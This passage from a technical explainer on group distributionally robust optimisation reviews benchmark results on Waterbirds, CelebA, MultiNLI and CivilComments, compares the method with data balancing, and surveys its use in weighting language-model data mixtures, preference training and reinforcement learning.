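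They took networks with earlier training on general images or text and trained them further on each task, either to minimise the average loss or with group DRO. Their group DRO algorithm resembles the game against a Hedge adversary, but each player makes only a small move at a time:

1. Pick a group at random, then a random training example from that group.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(eta·loss), using the loss on that example, and rescale the weights so that they sum to one.
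3. Change the network's parameters slightly to lower the loss on the example, with a step proportional to the group's weight.

This takes about as long as ordinary training. An earlier algorithm by Yonatan Oren and colleagues picked the group with the worst average loss at each step, but Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings.

The table gives the accuracy on new cases, in percent, for the group on which each network did worst.

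| How training ran | Waterbirds: average loss | Waterbirds: group DRO | CelebA: average loss | CelebA: group DRO | MultiNLI: average loss | MultiNLI: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, until the training loss was near zero | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 | – | – |
| Stopped early | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

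With the usual settings, group DRO made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI. It helped a great deal when training stopped early or when the penalty was 1,000 to 10,000 times its normal strength, though a stronger penalty didn't help on MultiNLI. Average accuracy was high throughout. With early stopping, group DRO's average accuracy was 0.6 to 2.8 points lower than ordinary training's.

### When every group has zero training loss

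In the first row of the table, every network was right on at least 99% of the training examples in every group, so the loss on each group, and therefore the worst-case loss, was close to zero. A network that fits every training example minimises both the average loss and the worst-case loss, so replacing one objective with the other changes nothing.

The adversary's weights also nearly stop changing. If its step size eta is 0.01 and one group's loss stays 0.001 higher than another's, then after 10,000 updates to each weight, the ratio of the first group's weight to the second's has grown only by a factor of e^0.1, or about 1.1.

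Performance still differs between the groups on new cases. A network can classify most of the birds by their background and memorise the 56 waterbirds on land, which gives it a perfect training score but no way to recognise a new waterbird on land.

A strong penalty or early stopping prevents the network from fitting every training example, so it has to make some mistakes. Under the strong penalty, ordinary training made them in the smallest groups. Its accuracy on the worst group of waterbird *training* images fell to 35.7%, while group DRO kept it at 97.5%. The penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so group DRO's good training result mostly carried over to new images. Regularisation without group DRO lowered accuracy on the worst group, as the first column of the table shows.

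Some of the gap remained under the strong penalty. Group DRO's accuracy on the smallest waterbird group was 15.4 points lower on new images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point lower for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to each group's training loss, where n is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant they chose by trial. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss of a group with 56 images and 0.03 to that of the largest group, which has 3,498. Adding these constants would not affect training on a fixed weighted average of the losses, but it changes which group has the largest loss. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on the waterbirds, where average accuracy fell by 2.9 points, and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

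### Balancing the groups instead

Group DRO might help only because it gives small groups more weight, which can be done more simply. Sagawa and colleagues also trained networks that saw each group equally often. In worst-group accuracy, these did nearly as well as group DRO on Waterbirds (88.0% against 91.4%) and CelebA (83.3% against 88.9%). On MultiNLI they reached 64.8%, worse than ordinary training.

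Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested the simple methods more thoroughly in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. *Reweighting* samples each group equally often, as before. *Subsampling* discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 bird photographs and 5,548 of the 162,770 faces. The researchers added a fourth dataset, CivilComments, in which the network detects toxic online comments and the groups depend on whether a comment mentions an identity such as a religion or race. For every method, they tried 50 random combinations of training settings and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on separate validation data. The table shows the worst-group accuracies on test data, in percent.

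| Dataset | Average loss | Reweighting | Subsampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 79.7 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 86.9 |
| Waterbirds | 85.5 | 87.6 | 89.1 | 87.1 |
| MultiNLI | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.9 | 78.0 |
| CivilComments | 61.3 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 69.9 |
| Minutes per pass over the data | 39 | 33 | 5 | 39 |

Group DRO is ahead of subsampling only because of MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, subsampling does slightly better on average and takes about an eighth as long per pass.

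Ordinary training also did far better than in the original study. Group DRO's lead over it shrank from 28 points to 2 on Waterbirds and from 41 to 7 on CelebA, though it stayed at 10 or 11 on MultiNLI. Much of the original advantage on images therefore came from the choice of training settings.

Group labels mattered most for choosing those settings. When Idrissi and colleagues chose them by average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels, worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for ordinary training, 14.9 for group DRO and 10.4 for subsampling. Using group labels in training, by switching from ordinary training to group DRO, raised worst-group accuracy by about 7 points.

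Subsampling also depends less on regularisation. With little regularisation, it lost 1.5 points, while group DRO lost 10.3 and reweighting 12. A known result about logistic regression suggests why. If a straight boundary can separate the two classes perfectly, training without regularisation converges to the boundary that is farthest from the nearest examples. Reweighting eventually has no effect because it doesn't change which examples are nearest, whereas discarding examples can remove the nearest ones and move the boundary. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data to equalise the groups can lower the worst-group error of such classifiers when the data have heavy tails (extreme values are fairly common). A larger group then tends to contain more extreme examples, which push the boundary towards the smaller group.

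The best argument for group DRO comes from MultiNLI. Only about 7% of its sentence pairs contain a negation, so the negation shortcut is mild, and Idrissi and colleagues think balancing is too drastic. Subsampling discards 96% of the pairs to remove the shortcut, whereas group DRO can use all of them and raise a group's weight only as far as its loss requires.

A similar advantage appears with small datasets. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) used training sets of about 800 images and compared group DRO with a method that retrains only the last layer on a small balanced subset. Group DRO generally corrected the networks better, although it took longer to converge. On one artificial dataset, it fixed about half the errors on the minority groups but reduced accuracy on the majority groups.

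### What has changed by 2026

Group DRO's scores on these benchmarks have changed little. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) lists its worst-group accuracy as 90.6% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 69.0% on CivilComments. The first two are within a percentage point of the best 2019 results, and the third is within a point of the 2021 result. Worst-group accuracy is now only two or three points below the average on the bird and face images, but still 21 points below on the comments.

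A model with good worst-group accuracy may still report unreliable confidence for some groups. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, studied classifiers that score every label and output the set of labels that pass a cut-off, chosen so that the set contains the right label 90% of the time. In one experiment with ordinary training and one cut-off for all images, the sets contained the right label for 89% of all bird photographs but only 51% of waterbirds on land.

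They then compared five ways of training the last layer of a network, including group DRO, on eight combinations of network and dataset. The choice of training method changed the worst group's coverage by up to 36 points when all groups shared one cut-off, but by at most 2.4 points when each group had its own. With separate cut-offs, every method came close to the 90% target. Separate cut-offs give reliable sets with much less computation because they don't require retraining, but they require knowing or predicting which kind of background a new photograph has.

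Training still affects how informative the sets are. In a task with two labels, a set containing both labels is always right but uninformative. In five of six comparisons, the best of the four methods designed to help small groups gave the worst group smaller sets than ordinary training.

### Weighting the sources of a language model's training text

Before a language model learns to follow instructions, it learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text from sources such as web pages, books and computer code. The interpolation problem is much less severe at this stage because the next word is often uncertain, so the loss can't approach zero, and because the sources compete for the model's capacity. Oren and colleagues therefore applied worst-case training to language models in 2019, with topics as the groups.

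Some sources are less predictable than others, so DoReMi, a 2023 method by Sang Michael Xie and colleagues, uses excess loss. According to *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026), DoReMi subtracts a reference model's loss from the current model's loss on each source and raises the weights of the sources with the largest differences. It then averages the weights over the whole run to set the proportion of each source in the training data.

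DoReMi keeps the adversary's average play, whereas game theory calls for keeping the learner's. It then trains the final model on a fixed average of the sources, using the adversary's average weights. As the earlier example of h1 and h2 showed, even the hardest weights can select a bad model when the losses aren't convex. Finding the weights also takes a lot of compute, because the search may have to go through much of the training text before they settle.

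### Training on people's preferences

A later stage of training uses pairs of responses to the same request, with a record of which one people preferred. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) changes the model so that the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the other. If most of the records come from one group of people, the model mainly learns that group's preferences.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, applied the worst-case loss to preference training. They trained Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. The preferred response to each question was the country's most common answer, and the rejected response was another option chosen at random. Over five runs, worst-case training gave a lower loss and higher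 accuracy on the worst country than the same method with an average loss. Worst-case training raised the weights of the two countries on which the model did worst before this stage of training.

The prompts included the country, so the model could learn to give different answers for different countries. This left less conflict between the objectives than in the hospital examples, where one function must serve everyone. Ramesh and colleagues also note that their method has no significant advantage when the groups are of similar size and difficulty.

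*AutoMixAlign* (Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues, 2025) used tasks as the groups. It trained a specialist model on each task's data, then trained one general model to minimise its largest excess loss on any task, measured against that task's specialist. The excess on an example counted as zero when the general model did better than the specialist. The reweighting version of the method draws equal amounts of data from each task and changes the weights of the tasks' losses. The resampling version changes how much data it draws from each task.

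The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model after training on three datasets, one each for general helpfulness, coding and harmlessness. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

| Training | Following instructions | Chat quality | Coding, test 1 | Coding, test 2 | Non-toxic responses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 35.3 | 8.6 | 49.9 | 50.5 | 51.6 | 39.2 |
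| Average loss, pooled data | 38.6 | 11.3 | 50.0 | 54.9 | 99.9 | 51.0 |
| Average loss, tasks sampled equally | 47.5 | 11.8 | 27.7 | 37.8 | 100.0 | 45.0 |
| Worst-case, reweighting | 48.4 | 17.8 | 54.3 | 55.5 | 95.9 | 54.4 |
| Worst-case, resampling | 43.6 | 13.0 | 55.8 | 53.7 | 99.8 | 53.2 |

Sampling the tasks equally cut the model's score on the first coding test almost in half. The paper highlights a gain of 9.42 points over this weak baseline, but the gain over pooled data is 3.4 points. In another experiment, with only helpfulness and harmlessness, equal sampling scored 53.2 on average and the two worst-case methods scored 53.5 and 53.8, a negligible difference. So the worst-case methods were useful mainly because they did well on every mixture, while each fixed weighting did badly on at least one.

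Training the specialists takes about as much computation as training the general model, so the whole procedure takes about as much as two ordinary training runs. This is less than the usual practice of trying many mixtures by hand.

Reweighting wastes data when one task needs much more data than the others. Corrado and colleagues used 11 tasks: one harmlessness task with 10,000 examples and ten copies of a coding task with 250 examples. Reweighting drew an eleventh of its data from the harmlessness task, about 1,100 examples in one pass, and at most 90% of the trained model's responses were non-toxic. Resampling drew more harmlessness data and quickly reached almost 100%.

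People may also differ in how much they value each goal. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) treats each set of weights on the goals as a possible user, and trains the model against an adversary that chooses which users to emphasise. An average over users can hide poor results for a few of them. The method limits how far the adversary can concentrate on a few users, and loosening this limit brings training closer to the pure worst case.

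### Choosing which task to practise

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from its own attempts at a task, so the learner can collect more data wherever it needs them. The theory supports this on-demand sampling, and in a simulator it takes only computing time. The 2026 method of Corrado and colleagues for training one agent on many tasks, introduced earlier for its normalised measure of shortfall, uses it. Each round, the method samples tasks according to their current weights, lets the agent attempt them, estimates how far the agent is from the target on each task and raises the weights of the tasks with the largest shortfalls. Every task keeps a minimum probability of being sampled.

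On six tasks in which an agent learns to move a simulated body, the method did better than the alternatives because it was the only one to learn both of the hardest, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. It took 40–70% of its samples from the ant for the first 50 million steps, while the others took about 30% from it for most of training and made no progress on it. One alternative sampled more from tasks on which the agent was improving fastest, so it sampled too little from the humanoid, where progress was slow but the agent was still far from the target.

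The method also had the highest average return on sets of 10 and 50 robot-arm tasks, mainly because it did better on the hard ones. A competing method that concentrated on the tasks with the lowest returns did poorly on several hard tasks. Whenever a task met the competing method's criterion for being solved, training on that task stopped abruptly and the agent's performance collapsed.

In a simple experiment with four mazes, the new method was the most efficient even when each maze had its own network. The networks couldn't help or interfere with each other, so the advantage came entirely from how the method divided training among the mazes.

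Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, trained language models on about 14,000 mathematics problems. They grouped the problems during training by how often the model had recently solved each one, so nobody had to label the groups. Their algorithm gives more weight to groups with a high recent average loss. On a 500-problem test, the share of correct answers rose from 50.6% to 63.2% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and from 73.5% to 76.2% for one with 8 billion. These figures are from the best point in each training run.

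Most of these results are averages over a whole test and don't measure the worst group. In a smaller experiment that did, the worst group's success rate rose from 33.9% to 39.6%.

This method calculates the loss by comparing each attempt at a problem with the model's other attempts at the same problem, so the loss isn't the failure rate. If all the attempts fail, they count as equally good, and the loss is zero apart from a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Problems that the model never solves are therefore unlikely to get much weight. In the experiments, most of the weight went to groups in which at least one of eight attempts had succeeded in 60–90% of recent rounds. The results support concentrating on problems that the model can nearly solve, which differs from protecting the worst group.

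### How these experiments differ from the theory

The proofs for group DRO assume convex losses, so they don't cover neural networks, whose losses aren't convex in their parameters. There has been some progress on non-convex models, but only on very small ones. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) proves an approximate guarantee for a single artificial neuron and leaves language models to future work.

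The guarantees also apply to averages over training, while practitioners keep one network. Sagawa and colleagues' theorem covers the average of the parameters over all steps. Corrado and colleagues' theorem for reinforcement learning bounds each task's shortfall averaged over the rounds, so an agent could satisfy the bound while alternating between forgetting one task and forgetting another.

Many experimenters keep the version of the network with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. This resembles the earlier search for a good round, but no theorem guarantees that a good round exists for group DRO, whose adversary uses Hedge. The choice can also be noisy. If a group has 100 validation images and the network's true accuracy on that group is 90%, the measured accuracy is typically off by about 3 points, which is larger than many of the differences between methods.

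The datasets are usually fixed, except in reinforcement learning. If the smallest waterbird group gets a quarter of the training steps, the network trains on each of its 56 images about 21 times every 4,795 steps, which makes them easier to memorise. On-demand sampling would collect new photographs instead of repeating these.

Someone also has to choose the groups in advance. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. Other methods need labels only for the validation data, and a few need none, such as the one that *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) proposes. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO can still work well when the groups are somewhat wrong.

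A guarantee for the listed groups doesn't cover a population outside them, such as a hospital that supplied no data. Dwork and colleagues cite 2025 experiments in which carefully tuned training for the lowest average loss was highly competitive with methods designed for unseen populations.
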